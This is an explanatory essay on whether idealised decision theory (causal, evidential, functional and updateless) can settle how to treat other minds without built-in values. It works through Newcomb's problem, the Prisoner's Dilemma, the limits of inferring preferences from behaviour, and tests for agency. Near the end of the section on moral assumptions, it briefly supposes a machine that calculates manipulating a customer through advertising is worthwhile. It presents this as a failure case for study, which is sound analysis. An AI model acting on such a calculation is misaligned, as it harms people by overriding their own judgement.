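# Can idealised decision theory settle how to treat other minds without being given values?

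## What the question asks

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions when it is not certain what each of them will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on decision theory start from the same rule, which is that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers after each is multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action.

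An idealised decision procedure is this recipe with every step made exact. Suppose someone finished one, justified it completely, and made it able to reason about itself. Call any system other than the agent "another mind" if it has its own beliefs and values, whether or not it is human. Would the procedure treat other minds correctly, even though nobody had written human values into it? There is some reason to hope so, because much decent conduct, such as keeping promises and returning cooperation, benefits an agent that reasons well. The worry is that the procedure only serves whatever ends someone gives it. How strong these two considerations are depends on what "correctly" means and on what the procedure is given before it starts.

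### Inputs and outputs

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) seek a process that takes a description of an environment and of one agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the safety of very capable AI, and they wanted to know what such a system's decision-making should approximate. Nobody could run this process, but it defines a good decision, so people could judge practical methods against it.

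Most of their paper deals with the phrase "if the agent takes this action". A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will do exactly one thing, so none of its other options will happen, and the procedure needs a rule for working out what would have followed from them. They write much less about what the agent wants. In a footnote, they assume preferences that some utility function can describe, in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. They add that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes the preferences. This simplification is harmless for their purposes, but it matters a great deal for the question here because it makes values one of the inputs.

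*Decision Theory* (Eggleston, 2017), a survey of the field's place in moral philosophy, gives the example of a doctor choosing between two antibiotics to treat an outbreak. The conventional one is certain to eradicate the disease partially, while the experimental one has a 30 per cent chance of eradicating it completely and a 70 per cent chance of doing nothing. If complete, partial and no eradication have utilities of 5, 2 and 1, the conventional drug has an expected utility of 2 and the experimental one 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, so the doctor should use the experimental drug. Utilities of 27, 21 and 19 give the same verdict, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. A "5" in one agent's utility function is therefore not comparable with a "5" in another's until somebody supplies a common scale. But a doctor who wished the patients ill could enter −5, −2 and −1. The same arithmetic,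 which does not test whether the utilities are good ones, then gives −2 for the conventional drug and −2.2 for the experimental one, and so favours the conventional drug.

### Four theories and one pair of boxes

The recipe can be written as

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\, U(o_j)$$

where *a* is an action, the *o*'s are the possible outcomes, *U* is the utility function, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did *a*, this outcome would come about". The main decision theories disagree about the arrow. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case for telling them apart, and the figures here are those of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box A holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box B holds either a million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy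 has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to leave A behind, and has left B empty otherwise.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the arrow stands for ordinary conditional probability. The agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had taken. Given that it takes only B, B is 99 per cent likely to be full, so that act is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting 1,001,000 and a 99 per cent chance of getting 1,000, which makes that act worth 11,000, so an EDT agent takes only B.

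Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already either filled B or left it empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability that B is full, then taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is 1,000 more for any value of *p*. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, but usually gets only 1,000 because the predictor foresaw this choice and left B empty. Defenders of CDT usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, so one-boxers end up richer without having chosen well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

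An agent following functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. The predictor worked from a model of the agent, so if the algorithm's output were different, her prediction would be different too. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as for EDT, 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one box. The two theories differ over correlations that involve no prediction. If a lesion in the arteries caused both a love of smoking and cancer, abstaining would be evidence of not having the lesion but would not prevent cancer. An EDT agent (on the textbook account) abstains, while an FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes, as a CDT agent would.

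FDT also needs an account of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it gives. This is a logical counterfactual, since the algorithm's output is as fixed as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such counterfactuals exists yet. Academic philosophers have raised other objections, including Wolfgang Schwarz in his review *On Functional Decision Theory*.

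Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The agent chooses a policy, a complete plan from possible observations to actions, that looked best before any observations came in. In Newcomb's problem as stated, this again means taking one box. Choosing a policy makes a difference if box B is also transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. A UDT agent leaves the 1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find B full. FDT gives the same answer here, and its inventors prefer a version that also ranges over policies. The remaining difference between FDT and UDT is technical. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai hopes to handle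 the logical suppositions by something like EDT's conditioning, whereas FDT uses something like CDT's intervention on a causal graph.

The four theories disagree only about the first factor in the formula. They all use the second, *U*, in the same way. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote on this, holds that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" and differ only over the standpoint from which to evaluate actions. So we could settle the controversy over Newcomb's problem without learning anything about what *U* should contain.

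### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Newcomb's predictor is an odd sort of other mind, since it makes no difference to her what happens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both parties have something at stake. Two players choose, separately and once only, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each pair:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
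| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows this. A CDT agent treats the other's move as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so both agents defect and each gets 1. An agent using FDT or UDT treats the two moves as outputs of one algorithm, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. It therefore cooperates. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the predictor's guess.

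### Three meanings of "correctly"

An agent can cooperate with another mind, to the benefit of both, without any human values in its code. Whether this answers the question depends on how we interpret it.

On a strategic reading, an agent treats other minds correctly if it deals with them effectively in pursuit of its own ends. It predicts them accurately, cooperates when that serves those ends, and does not let them exploit it. On an impartial reading, the agent must also give the interests of others their due weight, whatever its own ends are. On a derivation reading, the decision procedure must work out what is worth wanting, so that an agent that started with bad ends, or none, would reason its way to good ones.

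The twin case satisfies the strategic reading but not the impartial one. Soares and Fallenstein say in another footnote that the agent does not care about its opponent's utility and cooperates out of a selfish desire for the higher of the two symmetric payoffs. This indifference is clear if the twin is replaced with a simple program that always cooperates. The program's move does not depend on the agent's algorithm, so the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 3 for defecting. The agent defects and the program gets 0, even though the program was, if anything, friendlier than the twin.

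An agent could instead have a utility function that sums both players' payoffs, though this makes the large assumption that the payoffs measure the two players' welfare on one scale. If the partner cooperates, the totals are 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the partner defects, they are 3 and 2. Cooperation is better by 1 in either case, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma, and even CDT prescribes cooperation with a twin, a stranger or a known defector. A CDT agent with this utility function therefore cooperates with the harmless program that a selfish FDT agent exploits. It also gets a payoff of 0 against every defector, which is a poor result if only its own payoff matters. The decision theory and the utility function are specified separately, and in this example the concern for the other player comes entirely from the utility function.

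The procedure is not inherently selfish, because the formula works as well with a utility function about famine relief as with one about money, and it gives no reason to prefer either. Eggleston observes that decision theory usually starts from self-interest or well-being and largely leaves out fairness, rights and the golden rule. That is a convention of the field, and the procedure does not require it.

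### Valuing and cooperating

The word "morality" is similarly ambiguous. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists positions ranging from the view that there are facts about what everyone should value to the view that there are no normative facts at all. In a note, Dai says people use "morality" to mean either what an agent should value or cooperation and compromise among agents that may value quite different things. He suggests, as an example of the second, that most intelligent beings might end up merging their preferences through a "grand acausal bargain", in which parties who can never affect one another each work out what the others would agree to and keep their side of it. They would then all pursue the same compromise, but Dai does not count this under the position that most intelligent beings share values because there are facts about what one should prefer.

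The two situations might be hard to tell apart from outside, but the reasons for the agreement differ. A being that has discovered that suffering is bad has a reason to prevent it wherever it occurs, whereas a being that has struck a bargain has a reason to keep the terms with those whose agreement was worth having, and perhaps with nobody else.

The most ambitious use of decision theory in ethics is David Gauthier and Edward McClennen's attempt to derive morality from rationality alone. In Eggleston's reconstruction, they begin with the claim that people usually serve their own interests by being disposed to follow certain moral rules, such as keeping promises, even if the disposition is strong enough to make them comply when breaking the rule would benefit them more. They then add a principle that orthodox decision theorists reject: if it is rational to be disposed to follow a rule, then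 the acts it requires are also rational, including those that go against the person's interests. None of these premises is a moral claim, but the morality derived from them is a form of cooperation. The argument takes the person's interests as given and never revises them. Even if it succeeded completely, it would strengthen the case for the strategic reading but not for the derivation reading.

### What "without values" rules out

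"Without being given values" cannot mean that the agent has no utility function, because the formula cannot produce a number until *U* has content. Dai's original design for UDT codes a utility function directly into the algorithm, alongside the programs whose execution the agent cares about, and he calls translating a person's preferences faithfully into that form a major open problem. So on the strategic and impartial readings, the sensible question is whether good treatment of others follows for every utility function, or at least for nearly all of them. Only the derivation reading requires the procedure to supply *U* itself.

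The phrase "without being given values" rules out giving the system a list of human values or telling it to ask humans. It also rules out subtler forms of consultation. Soares and Fallenstein consider what to do if decision theory proves too hard to finish in time, and mention an "indirectly normative" approach, in which the system works out which decision theory humans would have wanted if they had had longer to think, instead of relying on its own judgement. A comment on Dai's post gives a shorter version, "do what my creator would want me to do". Neither spells out any values, but both tell the system to defer to particular people.

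The work of the economist John Harsanyi is a less clear case. He asked what principle people would rationally choose for their society if each had an equal chance of occupying any position in it, and he answered that they would choose to maximise overall well-being. The reasoning inside that set-up is pure decision theory. But Harsanyi chose the equal chances to make the choosers impartial, and Eggleston counts the design of the choice situation as the moral part of the argument. A procedure that builds in impartiality this way has been given a value, even if that value looks like a probability distribution.

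The phrase "without being given values" still allows the agent to learn about values for itself. To predict people, it has to represent what they believe and want, so an agent with no human values in its code could learn a great deal about human values. It would treat this knowledge like any other fact about its surroundings. A selfish player who learns that his opponent dreads a payoff of 0 can use this to predict her next move, but if she cooperates, his own payoffs are still 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. For her dread to matter to him in its own right, it would have to enter his utility function, and the formula for expected utility has no step that transfers it there from his model of the world.

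## Identifying another mind's beliefs and values

A player who learns that his opponent dreads a payoff of 0 already knows that he has an opponent, but an idealised procedure would start without that knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein's process receives a description of an environment, which could give the position of every particle without marking any of them as part of a person. Before the procedure can cooperate with other minds or give their interests any weight, it has to find them and work out what they believe and want. If doing so requires assumptions about what is valuable, somebody has to supply values at the first step.

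### Radical interpretation

Philosophers call this task radical interpretation. In a 1973 paper of that name, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences they hold true, and when. What a speaker holds true depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes. If she assents to a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining or, if she is always wrong about the weather, that it is dry. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter chooses a reading that makes the speakers mostly right in the interpreter's own view. He thought nobody could interpret anyone without it, because if a speaker were wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter would have no basis for working out what she meant.

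David Lewis's 1974 paper, also titled "Radical Interpretation", is closer to the question here. Lewis asks how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of the principle of charity also requires that we interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. The standard for this "ought" is what we believe and desire, or what we would have believed and desired in Karl's place.

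Charity about beliefs seems harmless, since people standing in the rain usually believe that it is raining. Charity about desires is a value assumption, and its effect depends on who is interpreting. A human who assumes that other humans want roughly what he would want in their place will often be right. An artificial agent that cared only about making paperclips and followed the same rule would wrongly conclude that everyone it met wanted to make paperclips.

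It would be better to rely on Karl's behaviour, without charity about his desires, but Lewis doubted that this would be enough. He wrote in 1983 that an interpreter who looks only for a fit with behaviour will face radical indeterminacy, because strange desires can explain ordinary behaviour when paired with suitably strange beliefs.

### Planners and rewards

A theorem with much the same conclusion applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them. Engineers usually assume that people act optimally, apart from random slips, and work backwards from their actions to a reward function, which plays the role of a utility function. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of near-optimality and asked whether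 an observer could infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, which specifies what she does in every possible situation. A planner *p* is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function *R* are compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They also give the observer perfect knowledge of π and of the environment. More observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she will do.

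Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs a policy π will output π for any reward function.

The smallest example is a person who takes A and leaves B.

| Planner | What she wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | A is worth 1, B is worth 0 | Takes A |
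| Takes the option with the lowest reward | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | Takes A |
| Takes A, whatever the rewards | Both are worth 0 | Takes A |

Someone who wanted to do this person a favour should give her A if she is rational and B if she is anti-rational, and need not give her anything if she wants nothing. Suppose she may prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent. A planner assigns a choice to each of these possibilities, so there are 2³ = 8 planners, and exactly 4 of them take A for any given preference. If the observer initially treats all eight as equally likely, seeing her take A does not change its opinion about her preferences.

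Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change what is best, and an observer who watches an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve most of the rest. Extra environments don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward, because whatever the person does in them can be attributed to the planner. A wrong guess about the reward can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

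### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out anti-rational planners.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can compute π by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a short program can also go in the other direction, from π to each of these pairs:

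- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

These pairs are the rows of the table, applied to a whole life. All of them are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, but they are useless. If the person maximises a reward for doing exactly what she does, then she wanted to lose her keys every time she lost them, and she has never made a mistake.

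A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, must contain much more detail. For instance, it must specify how much an irrelevant number sways the price she would pay for a bottle of wine, and why it sways her more when she is buying chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair is more complex than the useless ones. They can't prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the problem. They offer only suggestive evidence, which is that people disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple rule in several thousand years of trying.

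Another of their arguments doesn't need the conjecture. Suppose (*p*, *R*) is the right pair. Define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so a person with the opposite desires and the opposite planner would behave identically. Describing her takes only two more minus signs. An observer that gave the two descriptions equal weight would expect zero benefit from anything it did for the person it was observing, since every gain under *R* is an equal loss under −*R*.

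Program length depends on the programming language, and some language has a one-character name for the right pair, but choosing that language requires already knowing the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains when the measure counts running time as well as length. Penalising only complex planners, or only complex reward functions, fails too, because each of the useless pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

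### Beliefs and utilities

False beliefs count as part of the planner in this framework. But even an interpreter who knows that someone maximises expected utility may be unable to separate that person's beliefs from their wants. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

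Watching Ben open the can would probably settle the matter, but no number of choices can settle a worse version of the problem. The economist Robert Aumann described it in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives a person's probabilities and utilities from his choices. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation prefers a bet that pays out if she survives to one that pays the same if she dies. He may expect her to survive, or he may think that money would be worth little to him without her.

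Here are two sets of numbers for this man, assuming for simplicity that a second dollar is worth as much to him as the first.

| | Chance she survives | Value of a dollar if she does | Chance she dies | Value of a dollar if she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Pessimist** | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

A dollar payable if she survives has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 for the optimist and 0.4 × 2 for the pessimist, which are the same. For a dollar payable if she dies, 0.2 × 1 and 0.6 × 1/3 are also the same. The two men will therefore accept and refuse exactly the same bets. When utility can depend on the state of the world, the formula for expected utility becomes

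$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, U(a, s)$$

where *s* ranges over states of the world. We can multiply each *P*(*s*) by any positive number, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and divide *U* in that state by the same number. The products don't change, so neither do the choices. Further evidence doesn't help either. If the surgeon sees a good sign, the odds of survival go up by the same factor for both men, and their choices still agree. Savage's theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

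The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a friend knows that the true chance of survival is 0.5, and can get the man either 100 dollars if his wife survives or 200 if she dies. The man would choose the 100 whether he is the optimist or the pessimist. If he is the optimist, the friend should overrule him, because the 100 is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him and the 200 is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. If he is the pessimist, the friend should follow his choice, because the 100 is worth 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100 to him and the 200 is worth only 0.5 × 1/3 × 200 ≈ 33.

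An interpreter who knows either an agent's beliefs or its values can work out the other from its choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) contains an algorithm that recovers causal relations in an environment from the choices of an agent that acts optimally there. It mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision switches. But the algorithm needs the agent's utility function as an input.

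In practice, we would assume that the man's beliefs follow his evidence. If the hospital told him that the chances were even, he probably believes this, and the products 0.8 and 0.2 then imply that a dollar is worth 1.6 to him if she survives and 0.4 if she dies. This is charity about beliefs, and it requires no opinion about how much he ought to love his wife. It seems reasonable to build into an idealised procedure, which needs some account of how evidence should change beliefs anyway.

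### Assuming rationality

A similar assumption about planning would rule out anti-rational agents. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If A is worth 1 more than B to someone, she chooses A with probability *e*/(1 + *e*) ≈ 0.73, and someone with the opposite preference chooses A with probability 0.27. One choice of A is therefore evidence of about 2.7 to 1 that the person choosing prefers A, and ten in a row are evidence of about 22,000 to 1.

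This works if her mistakes are random. If she puts off her tax return every evening for ten days, the same calculation makes it nearly certain that she doesn't want to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead this method and that a wrong model of the person can produce disastrous decisions with high confidence. Researchers have improved the method by adding particular biases to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future. Each addition is a claim about which of her actions are mistakes, and her behaviour alone can't confirm it.

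### Evidence from inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a person's behaviour, but a complete description of the world would also include their brain. In an appendix, they consider Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him.

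Suppose we can read Alice's program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, it looks as if she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half, it looks as if she wants Bob. The program also counts against the anti-rational planner. To describe Alice as a lover of losing who always does the opposite of what she wants, we would have to add two reversals that appear nowhere in her program.

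This only works if the variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning represents that chance. Brains have no labels, so an interpreter has to work out what each internal state stands for. Davidson's interpreter had much the same problem with words. As part of her formal meta-ethics, June Ku has proposed explicit criteria for identifying which decision algorithm a brain implements.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that internal states contain goals in a readable form. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because the tasks were artificial and the classifier was given only raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifier itself may be at fault. Their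 more troubling argument is that a mouse may learn to look for something yellow and so find cheese, without representing cheese. Whether its goal is cheese or yellowness then depends partly on its surroundings, so a brain scan alone won't show which it is. An idealised procedure would also have a description of the surroundings, so I take this as a reason to examine both the brain and the surroundings, but the procedure would still have to determine whether the mouse wants cheese or yellowness.

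### Values that explain other values

People's values also support one another, so an interpreter can infer some of them from others. Nobody has observed how Emmanuel Macron's cousin reacts to scorpions, but de Font-Reaulx is confident that the cousin would not want one in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health and other things he surely cares about. On this view, we value most things for what they lead to. The value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes we value.

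Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. An interpreter who knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will get the vaccine, and one who sees her get it can infer something about how she feels about flu. An ordinary utility function doesn't show this connection, because it represents how much she values each outcome but not why.

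This helps an interpreter extend a few known values to many unknown ones, as de Font-Reaulx intended, but it doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the formula reverses the sign of everything else. She now likes having the flu, the vaccine is worth −6 to her, and she gets it because she always does what she values least. Her values are as well organised as before. The inferences depend on de Font-Reaulx's starting assumption that people pursue their values sensibly.

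### Formal tests for agents

All of this assumes that Miriam and Ben are agents and the can of anchovies is not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we treat something as an agent when this helps us predict it. The easiest way to predict a falling stone is to use physics, but the easiest way to predict a Go program is to suppose that it wants to win.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. An observer starts by assuming that a system is equally likely to be a device or an agent. A device reacts to its immediate inputs in a more or less fixed way. An agent has a goal and, with probability 1 − ε, takes one of the best actions for reaching it, where ε is an unknown error rate. The observer then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate, from the system's behaviour, the probability that it is an agent.

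They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was over a hundred million times as likely as the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as likely. But the result depends on what the observer thinks agents are like. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of mind would be almost certain that it was an agent, while one who didn't would be almost certain it was a device.

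The method identifies the magenta balloon as the goal because, with four directions to move in, an agent that often errs would scatter its moves. In a choice between only A and B, there is just one way to err. Orseau and colleagues' formula then gives a particular sequence of *T* choices, *k* of them correct, a probability of

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}$$

which is the same for *k* as for *T* − *k*. Ten choices of A in a row have a probability of 1/11 if the agent wants A, and also 1/11 if it wants B, since ε can be as high as 1. The anti-rational planner survives here too.

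Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach looks only at what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent that wants to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

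Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. The experimenter can also make the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

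This definition has some surprising consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on this one. Its criteria are whether a system generates actions towards an objective, has a model of their outcomes and adapts.

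Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises its expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes. This assumption settles the question that Armstrong and Mindermann raised by ruling out a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses its worst option, which would behave just like an ordinary mouse. Another assumption fails when two agents have the same utility function, so the procedure attributes all the decisions of a human and a robot that wants exactly what the human wants to a single agent. This is a problem for using the procedure to protect people from the machines that serve them, although Kenton and colleagues expect that a later version could separate the two.

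The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. To call something an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. These decisions make up a frame. We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting exactly that. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest preferring frames that predict well, which would rule out many silly ones.

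Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Experiments could answer some of these questions, at least given unlimited time. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that modelling two mice that watch each other quickly becomes intractable, but this matters less for an idealised procedure that nobody has to run. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) instead argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and that a definition should start from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

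### Which of these assumptions are moral

An agent that only wants to predict or outwit other minds doesn't need most of this. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person will do in every situation, including which offers she would accept and which threats would move her, but still cannot tell what she wants. So the theorem doesn't stop an agent from treating other minds correctly in the strategic sense, but it is a serious obstacle for an agent that is supposed to give their interests weight, because that agent needs to know what would be good for them by their own standards.

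Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever the observer has to add "normative assumptions", and compare the gap between behaviour and reward to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues from this that anyone building a machine to learn human values must face the question of whether there are moral facts. But the assumptions are of very different kinds, and many are not moral.

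Some of these are ordinary explanatory assumptions about how minds work, such as that beliefs tend to follow evidence, or that a description of an agent should match the mechanism inside it. An agent with no interest in morality would have reason to accept them. Ruling out anti-rational planners may be a matter of language. If some state in the mouse's brain steers it towards cheese however its circumstances change, then that state is arguably just what we mean by a desire for cheese, and calling it hatred would misuse the word.

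Standards of rationality are harder to classify. Many people choose between gambles in a way that violates Savage's axioms, a pattern known as the Allais paradox, and some stand by their choices after hearing the argument against them. Interpreters will attribute different desires to these people depending on whether they treat the pattern as a mistake or a preference. Deciding which it is requires a judgement about how people ought to reason, which is normative but needn't involve any view about what is morally good. An idealised decision procedure would come with a standard of rationality, but it isn't obvious that it should interpret everyone else by that standard.

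Lewis's charity about desires is a moral assumption, or at least a substantive one about what is worth wanting, and it can make an interpretation worse. In an example of Worley's, Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake. A machine convinced of the Golden Rule concludes that she can't really want any cake, because she wants others to go without it.

The interpreter needs further moral assumptions even after getting the psychology right. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who smokes because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. We may know precisely what he believes, what he wants now and what he would want if he knew better, and still have to decide which of these wants to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar choice for a machine that can change people, for instance through manipulative advertising. After the advertisement works, we could say that the customer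 wants the product, or that she wants what she always wanted and the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Both descriptions fit all her behaviour. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first may calculate that manipulating her is worthwhile, if the new desire is easy enough to satisfy and satisfying it interferes little with her old ones.

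## Cooperation between agents that reason alike

An agent that has worked out what other minds believe and want still needs a reason to do anything for them. The simplest reason in decision theory is the one that leads identical twins to cooperate. If two agents decide in the same way, neither can settle how to treat the other without also settling how the other will act. This reasoning includes no human values, and it works even if the two never communicate or meet again. How much good treatment it produces depends on how similar agents must be for it to apply, and on how many other minds are that similar.

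### Exact copies and imperfect matches

The Prisoner's Dilemma above is easier to follow as a choice about a gift. Each player either gives the other 2 or keeps 1, with the same payoffs as before. Exact copies always make the same move, so each should give.

Few agents ever meet an exact copy. Suppose instead that the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability *p*, whichever move the agent makes. (In the CDT calculation for the twins, *p* was the fixed chance that the other player cooperates.) Then

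$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 2p + 0(1-p) = 2p$$
$$EU(\text{defect}) = 1p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$$

Cooperating is better when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein likewise think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match the agent's move 90 per cent of the time.

The threshold falls as the gift gets larger. In the version of the dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player can give the other a million dollars or keep 1,000, and cooperation pays as soon as *p* is above 0.5005. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, works out the general rule. A gift that is worth *b* to the other player and costs the giver *c* is worth making if

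$$b > \frac{c}{P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D)}$$

where the first probability is the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and the second is the chance that the other cooperates if the agent defects. If the other player matches 80 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the gift must be worth at least five thirds of its cost. At 51 per cent it must be worth 50 times its cost.

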